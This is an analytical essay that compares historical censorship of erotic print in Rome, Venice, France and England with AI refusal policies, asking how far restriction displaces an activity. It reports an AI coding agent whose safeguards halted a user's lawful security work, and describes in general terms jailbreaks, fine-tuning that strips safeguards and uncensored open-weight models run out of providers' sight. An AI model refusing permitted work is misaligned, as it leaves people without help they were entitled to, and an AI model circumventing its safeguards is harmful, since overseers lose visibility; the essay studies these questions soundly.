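# Did Censoring Obscene Print Drive It Underground, and Do AI Refusals Do the Same?

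## What the displacement claim says and how to test it

Displacement is the part of a blocked activity that continues in another place, form or channel. Criminologists use the word for crime that moves when the police make one street or method harder to exploit. Critics of censorship have long argued, similarly, that banning books people want drives them out of sight but does little to end them. Authorities in Europe and America tried to suppress printed erotica between the 1490s and 1900, and historians still disagree about how much of the trade those efforts stopped and how much they displaced. Companies that run generative AI models, which produce text, images or code on request, now train them to refuse some requests, and critics of the refusals make much the same claim.

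The British House of Commons heard the claim made about print in August 1857, while debating a bill to let magistrates seize obscene books and prints. John Arthur Roebuck, the member for Sheffield, called the bill an attempt to make people virtuous by Act of Parliament. He said a man with a taste for such things "would get them in spite of all the laws they could pass", according to Hansard's report of the debate, *HC Deb 12 August 1857*. He also pointed to the gambling-houses and brothels in some of the best streets in London. Lord Lyndhurst, a former Lord Chancellor, had raised a more practical objection in the House of Lords in June, recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 25 June 1857*. The books and prints were small, so a shopkeeper could keep them in a retired part of the shop and bring them out only when a customer came for them. Roebuck predicted that buyers would go on buying and Lyndhurst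 that the police would not find the stock, and either prediction could have been right without the other.

A blunt example of the AI version is techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a software engineer. The engineer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for security weaknesses in the engineer's own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then its safeguards stopped the work. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to submit an identity document and wait several business days. The post argues that criminals need no approval because they use models whose safeguards someone has already removed, but it offers no evidence about what criminals do. It also combines two complaints that need separate tests: that refusals fail to stop misuse, and that they burden people with a lawful purpose.

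### What obscenity law did

Authorities controlled print through licensing, prosecution and seizure. Under licensing, a printer needed an official's approval before printing any text, whatever its subject. Prosecution came after publication. In England the charge was obscene libel, which meant publishing material that corrupts public morals and had been a common-law offence since 1727. It was illegal to trade in such material but not to own it privately. Pryor (2014) points out in *The 1857 Obscene Publications Act* that, because prosecution came after publication, copies could have reached buyers before the authorities knew a book existed.

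A conviction also left a dealer with most of his stock. *A Matter of Obscenity* (Hilliard, 2021) describes the Society for the Suppression of Vice, a private body that took traders to court about three times a year and nearly always won. A convicted dealer forfeited only the publications named in the indictment. In 1837 the society's secretary, Henry Prichard, complained that dealers handed the rest of their stock to others in the trade, or left a wife and a shopman to run the business while they were in prison.

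Parliament responded to Prichard's complaint with the *Obscene Publications Act* of 1857, which let a magistrate who accepted a sworn complaint send police into a house or shop in the daytime, by force if necessary, to seize any obscene material they found. The owner then had to argue why the magistrate should not destroy it. Hilliard stresses that the Act created no new offence. The proceedings were against the objects, so a hawker who lost a stock of postcards faced no personal charge unless a prosecutor brought a separate case for obscene libel. Seizure on its own therefore mainly added cost and risk to the trade, without making the goods unobtainable.

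### What a refusal policy does

A refusal policy is the set of rules and training by which a generative model declines certain requests. Under the Model Spec, the rules OpenAI (2025) publishes for its models, a model should follow instructions from users and developers except in categories where it must refuse or give a safe, limited answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which a user can change. A hard rule covers requests for help with making a bomb. The rule against abuse is a default, so a user who asks to be roasted generally can be. The company treats monitoring and the enforcement of its usage policies as further layers, outside the Model Spec. Because a refusal blocks only one answer, a company needs monitoring to notice that the same person keeps asking.

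Users can sometimes get around a refusal with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer what its refusal policy forbids. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions jailbreaks that phrase the request as a poem. When someone jailbreaks a hosted model, one that runs on a provider's computers, the provider can still log the exchange and ban the account.

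Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, alter them and run the result privately. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a developer that releases such a model gives up controls it would have over a closed one, such as checking who its customers are, watching for misuse, patching faults and withdrawing the product. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, after outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would go on working.

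Uncensored models are open-weight models that someone has altered, or trained from the start, to seldom refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) distinguishes them from jailbreaks because the change is permanent. It is in the model's weights, so no provider can patch it, and anyone can pass the altered copy on. On a private computer, such a model is an unmonitored channel, meaning no provider or authority can routinely see its use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that developers then cannot know when someone circumvents their safeguards.

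The two kinds of model overlap somewhat. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning, or further training, to remove safeguards from both the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2. A company can also host an uncensored model for paying customers and keep logs. That seems to be rare, though. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one uncensored model among the 529 offered by OpenRouter, a large reseller of access to models.

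### Four questions inside "pushed underground"

The phrase "pushed underground" contains at least four claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others:

- Did the total amount of the activity fall?
- How much of what left the old channel moved to another?
- Did the activity become harder to see?
- Did what moved become worse?

The 1857 debate shows how easily the total can mislead. Richard Malins, who supported the bill, said that London had had 54 shops for obscene books and prints thirty years before, and that prosecutions had cut them to about twenty. That is a fall of nearly two thirds in the number of shops, but it doesn't measure sales. Another supporter, a Mr Adams, said at the same sitting that pedlars carried the material all over the country and into schools, and that many of them made most of their money from it. If pedlars had taken over the closed shops'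 customers, the trade would have been no smaller, even if Malins's count was accurate.

The test also needs a definition of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists changes of time, place, target, method and type of offence. It excludes cases where a new offender takes over from an arrested one, which it calls replacement. Prichard's dealers passed their stock to colleagues, which would count as replacement. A censor wants to know whether the book still sells, whoever sells it, so for print and for AI it makes more sense to count both displacement and replacement.

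Loss of visibility matters only if somebody was watching before and acted on what they saw. In London, watching the trade was already laborious. Lord Campbell, the Lord Chief Justice and author of the 1857 bill, told the Lords that a policeman had to search an informer before and after each purchase to prove where the print had come from. A provider of a hosted model has logs of its use, so it loses more information when misuse moves to a private computer than the police lost when a print moved from the shop window to the back room.

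Criminologists call displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the one it replaces, and malign when it does more. For example, displacement is benign when a robber turns to petty theft.

### The arithmetic

If a restriction removes R acts from the channel it covers and M of them reappear elsewhere, the displacement ratio is D = M/R. D is 0 if none of them moved and 1 if all of them did. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives an example in which a target area loses 100 crimes and a comparison area gains 50, so D is 0.5 and the net reduction is 50.

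A restriction can also cause new acts, E, through publicity or because suppliers get better at serving the people it turned away. Sir Erskine Perry, who managed the 1857 bill in the Commons, opposed letting owners appeal to the quarter sessions (county courts) because he thought the hearings would advertise the books. Pryor writes that banning a text often made people curious about it. With AI, E would include the use of an uncensored model by people who had never met a refusal but tried the model because someone had made it easy to install.

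Finally, suppose an act elsewhere does k times as much harm as an act in the old channel. The change in harm is then proportional to k(M + E) − R. When E is zero, harm falls only if D × k is below 1, so the break-even value of k is 1/D. In the table, a restriction removes 1,000 acts and 300 of them reappear elsewhere, so D is 0.3.

| New acts (E) | Relative harm (k) | Harm elsewhere, k(M + E) | Change in harm |
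|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 150 | −85% |
| 0 | 2 | 600 | −40% |
| 0 | 3.33 | 1,000 | none |
| 0 | 4 | 1,200 | +20% |
| 100 | 2 | 800 | −20% |

The percentages are shares of the harm that the 1,000 removed acts would have done. The calculation excludes acts that continue in the old channel. Adding 100 newcomers halves the benefit at k = 2 and lowers the break-even value of k from 3.33 to 2.5.

People arguing about displacement tend to assume that k is above 1, because hidden acts can't be interrupted. But k can be below 1 when the substitute is a weaker tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in a November update, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that lag makes misusers less effective, harm falls even when every act moves to an open-weight model. How much the lag matters must depend on the task, since an older model may write a sexual story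 perfectly well but fail at a difficult network intrusion.

D is also an average over very different people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. Sophisticated adversaries can steal, copy or buy a substitute. Opportunists mostly take what is easy to get, so even safeguards that an expert can remove may deter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes the many users who lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from the few who are highly motivated.

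That difference can raise k without any act becoming more harmful. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 removed acts came from casual users and did one unit of harm each, and 200 came from determined users and did five each, for a total of 1,800 units. If 15% of the casual acts and 90% of the determined ones reappear elsewhere, then 300 acts have moved, as before, but they do 1,020 units of harm. The number of acts has fallen by 70%, but the harm has fallen by only 43%. The average relocated act is about 1.9 times as harmful as the average removed one because the determined users, whose acts did more harm, were more likely to move.

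The formula omits the burden on lawful users. Commey recommends measuring the misuse that safeguards deter separately from the friction they add to legitimate work. The engineer with the unfixed security flaw is an example of that kind of friction, and so are the London booksellers Richard Monckton Milnes spoke for in 1857. They bought whole libraries at a time, could not know every volume in stock, and feared that a rival would bring in the police by swearing a complaint against them.

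### What evidence would settle it

A proper test needs counts of the activity before and after the restriction, both in the old channel and in the places it might have gone. It also needs a comparison group that the restriction did not affect, to show what would have happened anyway. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (Bowers and Johnson, 2003) develops a measure of this kind, the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in crime around a target area with the change inside it, using a control area as the baseline.

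Policing research of this type gives little support to the idea that displacement is inevitable. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that displacement is the exception, that it is usually smaller than the gain when it does occur, and that crime falls in neighbouring, untargeted areas at least as often. These findings give reason to doubt that D is always near 1, but they mostly concern offences tied to a place, such as burglary, where an offender who moves has to learn a new district. They are a poor guide to the value of D for AI because a downloaded file works the same anywhere.

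Neither the print record nor the AI record fully meets the standard. For nineteenth-century London, we have counts of shops and prosecutions, but no series of sales figures and no comparable city without the law. Hansard records that in December 1857 Campbell, wanting to show that his Act was working, asked for an official report on the complaints, the warrants and their results. Such a report would measure what the police did, but not the size of the trade.

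AI providers can count refusals, but they cannot track users who leave, so their logs don't show whether a user dropped the idea or downloaded an uncensored model. Download counts are only a rough measure of use. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* warns that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, publishes no per-user figures, that one person may download the same model repeatedly, and that some repositories show no download count. Michigan Public could find only anecdotal evidence of what people do with altered models. Researchers have come closer to measuring displacement in studies of bans on online communities, where they could count posts on both the old site and the new one.

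The gaps also bias the answer. If observers in the example above found only a third of the relocated acts, they would put M at 100 and D at 0.1, and conclude that each relocated act had to be ten times as harmful before the restriction backfired, when the true figure is 3.33. Collecting striking cases of misuse biases the answer the other way, because a case shows that M is above zero but not how many people stopped.

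## Rome and Venice: the first suppressions of erotic print, 1490s to 1564

The record is thinnest for the first decades of print. Johannes Gutenberg developed the movable-type press in Mainz in the mid-fifteenth century, and a German immigrant, Johannes of Speyer, opened the first press in Venice in 1469. Before print, scribes copied texts by hand, so an erotic poem seldom went far beyond the friends of the patron who had paid for it. A printer could make hundreds of nearly identical copies and sell each for far less than a manuscript, which brought in buyers outside the elite. Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2021), in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, put a normal Venetian print run in the sixteenth century at 800 to 1,000 copies. Anyone who wanted to destroy a work now had to find nearly every copy, because a rival printer could reset the text from just one.

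### Controls before the Index

The first papal rules on printing targeted heresy. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) begins with 1479, when Sixtus IV let the rector of the University of Cologne punish people who printed or sold heretical books. Innocent VIII issued a more general regulation in 1487. In 1501 Alexander VI told bishops and inquisitors in four German cities to stop the printing of forbidden books. Spain went further in 1502 and required a permit to print or import any book. States, universities, guilds and the Church each ran their own controls, with uncertain results.

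On 7 February 1497, followers of the Dominican friar Girolamo Savonarola burned mirrors, cosmetics, playing cards, pictures they thought lascivious and books, including Boccaccio's, in the main square of Florence. They had collected the items from house to house and needed no licensing law to burn them. The bonfire destroyed only what Florentines had handed over, and presses in other cities could go on printing the same titles. No full inventory survives, so nobody now would know of a work whose only copies burned that day.

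### I Modi

*I Modi* ("The Positions") is the first well-documented case of a government trying to destroy an erotic printed work. About 1524 the painter Giulio Romano drew a series of couples having sex in different positions. Marcantonio Raimondi, an engraver in Rome, copied the drawings onto metal plates and printed them. The prints circulated privately among the city's upper classes, according to The New York Review of Books, until Pope Clement VII had all the plates and almost all the prints destroyed and imprisoned Raimondi. Giulio escaped punishment. He had taken a post in Mantua, outside the pope's territory, and had not put the pictures on sale.

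The poet Pietro Aretino wrote sixteen sonnets to go with the pictures, in language as explicit as the images. In the usual account, he helped to get Raimondi out of prison and then wrote the poems. *Dangers of Response*, an article on the censorship of the work, says instead that Clement banned the prints and imprisoned Raimondi only after the sonnets and prints were published together as a book in 1526. Or Aretino may have written the sonnets in Venice, after leaving Rome in 1525. Finestre sull'Arte's *The Ways of Giulio Romano* recounts that he left after a hired attacker stabbed him on 28 July. He had quarrelled with Gian Matteo Giberti, a powerful papal official, so the sonnets may not have been the reason for the attack. The artist and biographer Giorgio Vasari, one of the main sources, wrote decades later, and the art historian Bette Talvacchia argues that he was more interested in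 making the story a warning than in getting the events right.

Whether the sonnets came before or after the arrest affects what the case can show about displacement. If they came after, the pope's action helped produce a more explicit work than he had suppressed. If they came before, he was reacting to a book that already existed, and the later editions only replaced what he had destroyed.

Copies did appear. The New York Review of Books dates a crude woodcut edition, with pictures and poems, to Venice in 1527. Historians think another engraver, Agostino Veneziano, made a replacement set of plates around 1530. Between 1531 and 1535, the potter Francesco Xanto Avelli painted a dish whose figures take their poses from at least four of the scenes, so he had probably seen a set. In the seventeenth century, fellows of All Souls College, Oxford, were secretly printing a version on the university's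 press when a dean, John Fell, impounded the plates.

Very little of this material survives, and scholars disagree about some of it:

| Material | What survives | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Giulio's drawings | Nothing | None |
| Raimondi's engravings | Two prints at most | Finestre sull'Arte counts prints in Paris and Vienna as originals; other scholars think they are copies |
| Engravings of about 1530 | One whole image and nine fragments in the British Museum | Agostino Veneziano is the likely engraver, but others may have helped |
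| Woodcut booklet | One copy, with a leaf missing | Dates range from 1527 to about 1555 |
| Aretino's sonnets | The text | When he wrote them |

Scholars reconstruct the series by matching these remains. An oval fragment in London, the Vienna engraving and the eleventh woodcut in the booklet all show the same scene, which suggests a common source. An engraving in Madrid of a couple beside a cradle matches nothing in the booklet or the London fragments, so the series probably included scenes that both lack. The booklet came to light only in the 1920s, and nobody has found a second copy. Many of the borders around its pictures are broken, a sign that the printer had used the blocks many times, so many other prints from them may have been lost. The Critic calls the booklet a pirate edition and says the later engravings and woodcuts give only a poor impression of Raimondi's work.

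Clement therefore suppressed the original prints but not the designs. Production moved from Rome to Venice, and from fine engraving to cheap woodcut. Nobody can calculate a displacement ratio for the series, because nobody knows how many prints Raimondi made or how large the later editions were.

Artists also found a form the authorities would accept. Jacopo Caraglio's *Loves of the Gods*, a set of prints from the same period, showed explicit sex between figures from ancient mythology. In a synopsis of Talvacchia's book *Taking Positions*, the bookseller Powell's describes mythology as the cover that made such pictures legitimate. The French doctor Charles Estienne later turned Caraglio's figures into anatomical illustrations. Both men worked openly, so this shift to mythology and anatomy did not drive erotic images underground.

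### The Index and its exceptions

Rome's first general list of banned books, the Pauline Index of 1559, included Boccaccio and Machiavelli as well as religious writers. Its successor, the Tridentine Index of 1564, added ten general rules. Rule VII banned books that set out to describe or teach lascivious or obscene things, and required bishops to punish their owners severely. It exempted ancient pagan authors because of their elegant style, provided that nobody read them to children. An educated man could therefore keep his Ovid or Martial. English authorities later made a similar distinction, tending to spare expensive books for educated buyers.

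Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2024) point out that Rule VII did not define obscenity. Two inquisitors could therefore treat the same book differently, and a publisher could not be sure in advance which books were safe.

The Index also allowed expurgation, so a publisher could sell a banned book once an approved editor had removed the offending passages. The best-known example is the *Decameron* that the Giunti press published in Florence in 1573, after a commission of Florentine scholars had revised it under Rome's supervision. The scholars turned sinful priests, monks and nuns into lay people but left much of the sex, which suggests that the Church objected more to mockery of the clergy than to the erotic stories. Readers had less reason to look for an illegal *Decameron* once they could buy a legal one.

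Expurgation could be slow and haphazard. Booksellers could not sell a book while it awaited correction, which could take months or years. *Ariosto censurato* (2025) finds that censors wanted changes to several lascivious episodes in the works of the poet Ludovico Ariosto. Yet they missed a stanza in his *Orlando Furioso* that openly endorsed justification by faith alone, a central Protestant doctrine.

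The Church also gave some theologians, jurists and other scholars permission to read prohibited books. This was an early case of graded access, in which only approved users can get certain material.

### Enforcement in Venice

Venice accounted for almost half of the books published in Europe, so the Index's success depended heavily on the city. The Republic had resisted Rome for decades until 1547, when it needed allies and set up its own tribunal for heresy. Its local indexes of 1549 and 1554 never came into force, but it enforced the Pauline Index. Comino and colleagues cite a count of 101 press prosecutions between 1547 and 1585. Inspectors systematically searched shops and warehouses from 1569 to 1571 and confiscated thousands of books, while customs officers examined imports.

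Fines were usually lighter than the 50 to 100 ducats the law allowed, and losing the stock often hurt more. The tribunal also required people it caught with a banned book to name the seller. The historian Paul Grendler concluded that it "quarantined all but a few Italians against Protestant literature". Comino and colleagues infer from such work that the black market was small and dealt mainly in religious books. This is evidence against large-scale displacement, but a tribunal set up to find heretics would have been more likely to record smuggled religious books than erotic ones.

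### What happened to the publishers

To measure the effect on legal publishing, Comino and colleagues compared firms that had printed books the Church later banned with firms that had printed almost none. The 2021 version of the study covers 27 family firms active both before 1540 and after 1575. The researchers classed 18 as exposed; on average, about 3% of what those firms published between 1500 and 1547 later appeared on an index, compared with 0.02% for the other nine. They then subtracted the change in the nine firms' output from the change in the 18 firms' output (a difference-in-differences design), which removes the effect of anything that affected all Venetian publishers equally.

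The two groups followed similar trends until 1559. From then on, the exposed firms published about 6.4 editions a year. They would have published 13.1 if the earlier gap between the groups had persisted, so the shortfall was 6.7 editions a year, or 51%.

Part of that gap came from rivals' gains. Compared with 20 German and Swiss firms, which were largely beyond the reach of the Index, the exposed firms each lost about three editions a year and their rivals each gained about three. With 18 firms losing and nine gaining, that makes roughly 54 editions lost and 27 gained each year, or a displacement ratio of about 0.5. The true ratio may be higher, because new firms also entered the trade faster after 1559, at seven a year instead of 5.5. But these figures cover editions of every kind, and the trade that moved went to competitors selling mostly permitted books, so they provide little evidence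 about whether banned books moved to secret presses.

The fall was also much too large to consist of banned titles alone, which had made up only about 3% of the exposed firms' output. Literature in Italian and its dialects declined most. The exposed firms became less willing to publish living authors, including those no index had named.

It is harder to explain why, among the exposed firms, those with the most banned titles did not shrink more than those with only a few. Comino and colleagues suggest that the number did not matter because a single banned title could bring arrest or excommunication. The nine other firms may also have grown for reasons unrelated to censorship. Gardane, one of the market leaders by the 1580s, published music, which gave the censors little to object to and may simply have been selling well. Still, a gradual change in taste does not easily explain the break in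 1559.

### Did banned authors move abroad?

Becker and colleagues tracked authors instead of firms, recording for each decade whether an author was printed in each city within 500 kilometres of the place that had issued an index. After the University of Paris published its list in 1544, a listed author's chance of being printed in a given city fell by about two thirds compared with unlisted authors.

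Older histories claim that the Paris lists sent the city's book trade to Lyon and Holland. Becker and colleagues found a larger effect inside France than outside it, which fits the view that an index had less force abroad. But printing of listed authors also fell in the foreign cities, where it should have risen if printers there had taken over the banned authors in large numbers. The study does find some movement over longer distances. Printers in northern Italy had once published Martin Luther, but his works increasingly came from Protestant territories to the north-east.

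The results for Italy are less clear. After the Roman Index of 1559, listed authors were somewhat less likely to appear in print, but the number of their editions did not clearly fall. The study also finds a fall after the Venetian list of 1549, which never came into force and had no visible effect on the firms Comino and colleagues studied. Printers may have dropped the named authors as a precaution and published others instead. Or something else may have been reducing demand for those authors, in which case some of the effect the study attributes to other indexes may be doubtful too.

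In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, published by the Stockholm School of Economics, Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix estimate that censorship reduced the publications of scholars in Italy by 43%. These studies show that the Index could shrink the legal book trade, but none of them isolates erotic books, and an erotic print without a named author or publisher would not appear in their figures.

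### What the surviving copies hide

Historians can study only the works that left some trace, and this makes censorship look less effective than it was. Suppose printers published 20 erotic works and the authorities destroyed every copy and record of 12 of them. A historian would find only the eight that survived and might conclude that suppression always failed, when it had succeeded 60% of the time. *I Modi* is famous partly because it survived in copies. Historians would not know about a similar set of prints if the authorities had destroyed it before anyone copied or described it.

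The same losses can bias a count of editions in the opposite direction. Comino and colleagues took their figures from a census of Italian books that includes an edition only if at least one copy survives. If inquisitors burned every copy of some editions, those editions would be missing from the census, and printing would seem to have fallen more than it did.

To gauge this problem, the researchers searched the census for the books named in the indexes and found more than 90% of them. Most of the rest were Bibles and anonymous prayer books, which are hard to identify. Total destruction of a listed book therefore seems to have been rare. The check cannot cover works that were never listed, and loose prints were easier to destroy than books in scholars' libraries.

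A surviving copy does not show that a ban failed, because it may have been printed before the ban. Giovanni Battista Gelli's *I Capricci del Bottaio*, which was on the 1559 Index, survives in Venetian editions from the early 1550s, but the researchers found no new edition after the ban.

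## France: foreign presses, smuggling and the closing of the border, 1750 to 1789

The French trade in forbidden books left far better records than the Italian one. The Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN), a publisher and wholesaler in a Swiss principality under Prussian rule, sold books into France from 1769, and its account books and tens of thousands of its letters survive. The historian Robert Darnton used them to describe a large clandestine trade that printed, smuggled and sold prohibited books. The historians Simon Burrows and Mark Curran later studied the same archive and came to doubt that the trade was as large, or the French government as helpless, as Darnton had suggested.

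### Permission and privilege

Anyone who wanted to publish legally in France had to submit the manuscript to a royal censor. If the censor approved it, royal officials and then the booksellers' guild entered the book in their registers, as Cerf explains in *La Censure Royale à la fin du XVIIIe siècle*. Many approved books carried a *privilège*, an exclusive right to sell the work, which the owner could divide and sell to other guild members.

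According to *Reading, Writing, and Publishing in Eighteenth-Century France* (Darnton, 1971), a few Paris families controlled this system. In 1666 Louis XIV's minister Colbert had settled a trade war between Paris and the provinces by effectively ruining the provincial printers. That left 36 master printers and about a hundred master booksellers in Paris, and the rules favoured their widows, sons and sons-in-law when a place came free. The guild's officers also policed the trade, inspecting imported books on Tuesdays and Fridays and searching for illegal presses. They had good reason to be thorough, because smuggled editions undercut their own. A member who printed forbidden books risked losing a business that his family expected to inherit.

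When a book was too risky for a censor to endorse but not worth banning, the government could grant it a tacit permission, which let it circulate without formal approval. Malesherbes, who became director of the book trade in 1750, granted these permissions freely. He argued in his memoranda that strict rules sent the printing of such books, and the profits, abroad. Negroni's *La médiation politique selon Malesherbes et Rousseau* describes him as steering between rigorous enforcement and freedom to publish.

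A publisher who received a tacit permission had to put a false place of publication on the title page, usually a foreign one, as Burrows notes in *Forgotten Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*. A book marked "Amsterdam" might have come from a Paris press with the government's knowledge. Anyone who relied on title pages would overestimate how much printing had moved abroad.

Much of the illegal printing for French readers had moved abroad. Firms beyond the reach of the French police surrounded the country, from Amsterdam and Brussels through the Rhineland and Switzerland to papal Avignon. They supplied French readers with books that no French censor would pass, much as Paris would later supply erotica to English readers. They also printed cheap pirated editions, copies of legal French books made without the permission of whoever held the *privilège*.

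The tax on paper also helped the foreign printers. The French government had occasionally taxed printing paper, but never at a ruinous rate. In March 1771 it imposed a much heavier tax but let paper be exported duty-free, so a ream that cost 11 livres in Paris cost 8 in Switzerland. That September it put a duty of 60 livres per quintal (100 pounds) on imported books, and the STN suspended all its shipments to France. The government cut the duty to 20 livres in November and abolished it in 1775. Someone then complained to the ministry, in an unsigned memorandum, that the Swiss could sell French books for half the French price. Tax had therefore driven some printing abroad, and a more tolerant censor would not have brought it back.

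### From the order to the shop

The STN's printed catalogue gave the firm's name and address and listed only inoffensive books. The firm listed *La Fille de joie*, the French translation of John Cleland's erotic novel *Fanny Hill*, in a second, handwritten catalogue that circulated in secret.

The STN did not publish pornography itself. It got such books from other printers by exchange, according to History Today's review of Darnton's *A Literary Tour de France*. According to The New York Review of Books, publishers normally swapped their editions sheet for sheet, but a sheet of a forbidden book counted for more in a swap because of the risk. Exchange let a small firm offer hundreds of titles it had not printed.

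Books travelled as unbound sheets in bales of about 50 pounds, which made forbidden books easy to hide. Packers slipped their sheets between those of a respectable work, which the trade called larding. One retailer told the STN to "lard" or "marry" *Fanny Hill* with the Gospel.

The bale could then cross the border in two main ways. Porters could carry it through the Jura mountains. In October 1783 François Michaut, the STN's agent on the Swiss side, quoted 12 livres a quintal for the trip to Pontarlier, plus a drink for each porter. At that price the porters were not responsible for lost goods, and the STN had to guarantee that the books were harmless, because a porter caught with forbidden books could be branded and sent to the galleys. A bookseller who wanted more security could pay an "insurer", who guaranteed safe passage and employed his own smugglers, but this cost much more.

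The other way was to use false paperwork, which could get a wagonload of forbidden books through on the main road. A customs permit called an *acquit à caution* let a shipment travel from the border to a named French town without inspection. An official bookseller there was supposed to examine the books, sign the permit and send it back. If he was in league with the STN, he signed it and either sold the books himself or forwarded them towards Paris for a commission.

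Books for Paris usually stopped at Versailles, where a widow named Madame La Noue kept a depot. Smugglers then took them into the city in small quantities. La Noue charged three livres for a large package, which her nephew left at a hiding place on the edge of Paris. She prided herself on her precautions, but in January 1783 she admitted that officers had followed a driver to her door and seized six crates. Even delivery to a shop was not always safe. Darnton (2012), in *Review of The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe, 1769-1794*, thinks that Pierre Desauges, the Paris bookseller who took the most STN books, was probably a police spy who helped arrange confiscations.

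### Why pornography and philosophy shared a label

The STN headed its secret list *livres philosophiques*, "philosophical books". The list included *Vénus dans le cloître*, an erotic dialogue set in a convent, as well as Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Social Contract*, the atheist *Système de la nature* by the baron d'Holbach, and memoirs of Louis XV's mistress Madame du Barry. The police called the same books *mauvais livres*, "bad books". Smuggling Rousseau carried much the same risk as smuggling *Fanny Hill*, so dealers put both under one label and priced, packed and moved them together.

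Darnton argues that by treating its critics as pornographers, the regime pushed philosophy towards abuse of the court and the Church. Some books did combine sex and philosophy. In *Thérèse philosophe* (1748), a young woman's sexual education alternates with lessons in materialism and atheism. But that novel appeared decades before most of the STN's trade, and writers may have mixed the two because readers liked it. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also doubts that a label invented by booksellers reveals how people read. Readers were unlikely to confuse d'Holbach's long, gruelling treatise with *Thérèse*.

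Historians' counts of "philosophical" or "libertine" books combine atheism, political scandal and erotica, so they can't be used to measure erotica alone.

### What the STN's orders show

In *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (1995), Darnton tried to establish which illegal books French people most wanted. He counted the copies that the STN's regular French customers ordered, and ranked the titles. A companion volume lists 720 forbidden books. The top five were:

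1. *L'An 2440*, a utopian novel by Louis-Sébastien Mercier
2. *Anecdotes sur Mme la comtesse du Barry*, a scandalous biography
3. D'Holbach's *Système de la nature*
4. Mercier's *Tableau de Paris*, a description of city life
5. The abbé Raynal's history of European trade and colonies in the Indies

*Fanny Hill* came fourteenth and *Thérèse philosophe* fifteenth. Darnton found that the results broadly agreed with lists of books seized by customs, inventories from police raids and the secret catalogues of other Swiss publishers.

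Burrows and Curran instead built a database from the STN's accounts, covering 413,000 sales of about 4,000 editions. They concluded that the archive was a poor guide to France as a whole. Curran (2013) reports in *Beyond the Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* that over 90% of the works the STN sold came from its own presses or from elsewhere in French-speaking Switzerland. The STN's customers included many Protestants, who bought psalters and Bibles. Its best-selling work was a pamphlet about a Genevan court case, which it had printed for one of the people involved.

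Orders did not always lead to deliveries. In 1772 a customer named Desbordes asked for two of d'Holbach's attacks on Christianity, but the STN did not trade in either until after 1775, when Genevan editions became available. Burrows found that some dealers even ordered books that had never been written. He adds that experienced booksellers tended to order from the STN's catalogue, so the orders partly reflect what the firm offered.

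Darnton replied that sales figures have a worse bias. They overrepresent whatever the STN printed, including pamphlets that their authors had paid for. Many buyers placed one trial order and never returned, and others were wholesalers who sent the books on to unknown places. When a popular title ran out, the accounts recorded the few copies sold but not the dozens more that customers wanted. Orders from steady customers, he argued, at least show what readers were asking for. He conceded that he had overstated how far the STN's network reached beyond Switzerland.

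Orders are better evidence than sales of what people wanted to read, but worse evidence of what reached them. A historian needs both to judge censorship, because an order that nobody could fill may be a sign that censorship worked. Darnton's ranking cannot show this because it combines twenty years of orders in one table, so a book that sold well in 1775 and disappeared after 1783 looks the same as one that sold steadily throughout.

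### What the illegal half contained

Darnton and the historian Roger Chartier both estimated that about half of the books circulating in France were illegal in some way. Burrows accepts that figure but disagrees about what the books were. He estimates that well over three quarters of them were pirated copies of permitted works. The table gives some of his totals for roughly the last twenty years before the Revolution.

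| Type of book | Estimated copies |
|---|---|
| All books printed in French, anywhere in Europe | 50–60 million |
| Pirated editions of titles that printers could license from 1777 | 12 million |
| Books with a tacit permission | 3.7 million |
| Libertine books entering circulation in France | just under 3 million |

Libertine books therefore come to 5 or 6% of everything printed in French. Their share within France would have been higher, because many of the 50–60 million never went there. Burrows reached the libertine figure partly by comparing Darnton's list with the forbidden books that the police kept in a secret store in the Bastille, so that figure depends to some extent on what the police had seized.

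Much of the illegal trade was in pirated books like those found in Besançon, near the Swiss border. In 1778 inspectors there found 18,730 pirated copies of *L'Ange conducteur*, a Catholic prayer manual, in a town of 32,000 people. Charles-Antoine Charmet, whom Darnton had treated as a specialist in forbidden books, took about 7,000 volumes from the STN over almost twenty years, of which 1,661 were libertine. On the day of the inspection he declared only 32 pirated copies. But the inspectors had come only to legalise pirated books, so he would have been foolish to show them any pornography he had.

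The claim that "half the books were illegal" counts pirated books as well as censored ones, so it is a poor measure of how well censorship worked. A pirated prayer book was illegal because it broke a Paris publisher's monopoly, although no censor objected to its contents. Its success is evidence that the monopoly was hard to enforce, but little evidence about whether the state could keep erotica out.

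### The measures of 1777 and 1783

On 30 August 1777 the government issued a new code to bring the pirates within the law. Booksellers could have their pirated stock stamped and then sell it openly. Records survive for forty towns, where inspectors stamped about 416,000 copies, and Burrows estimates that booksellers across France held about two million pirated copies. A new licence, the *permission simple*, also let printers reissue certain older titles legally. In the code, the government conceded that provincial printers had broken the law because they had no legitimate way to use their presses. Malesherbes had made a similar argument about printing that went abroad.

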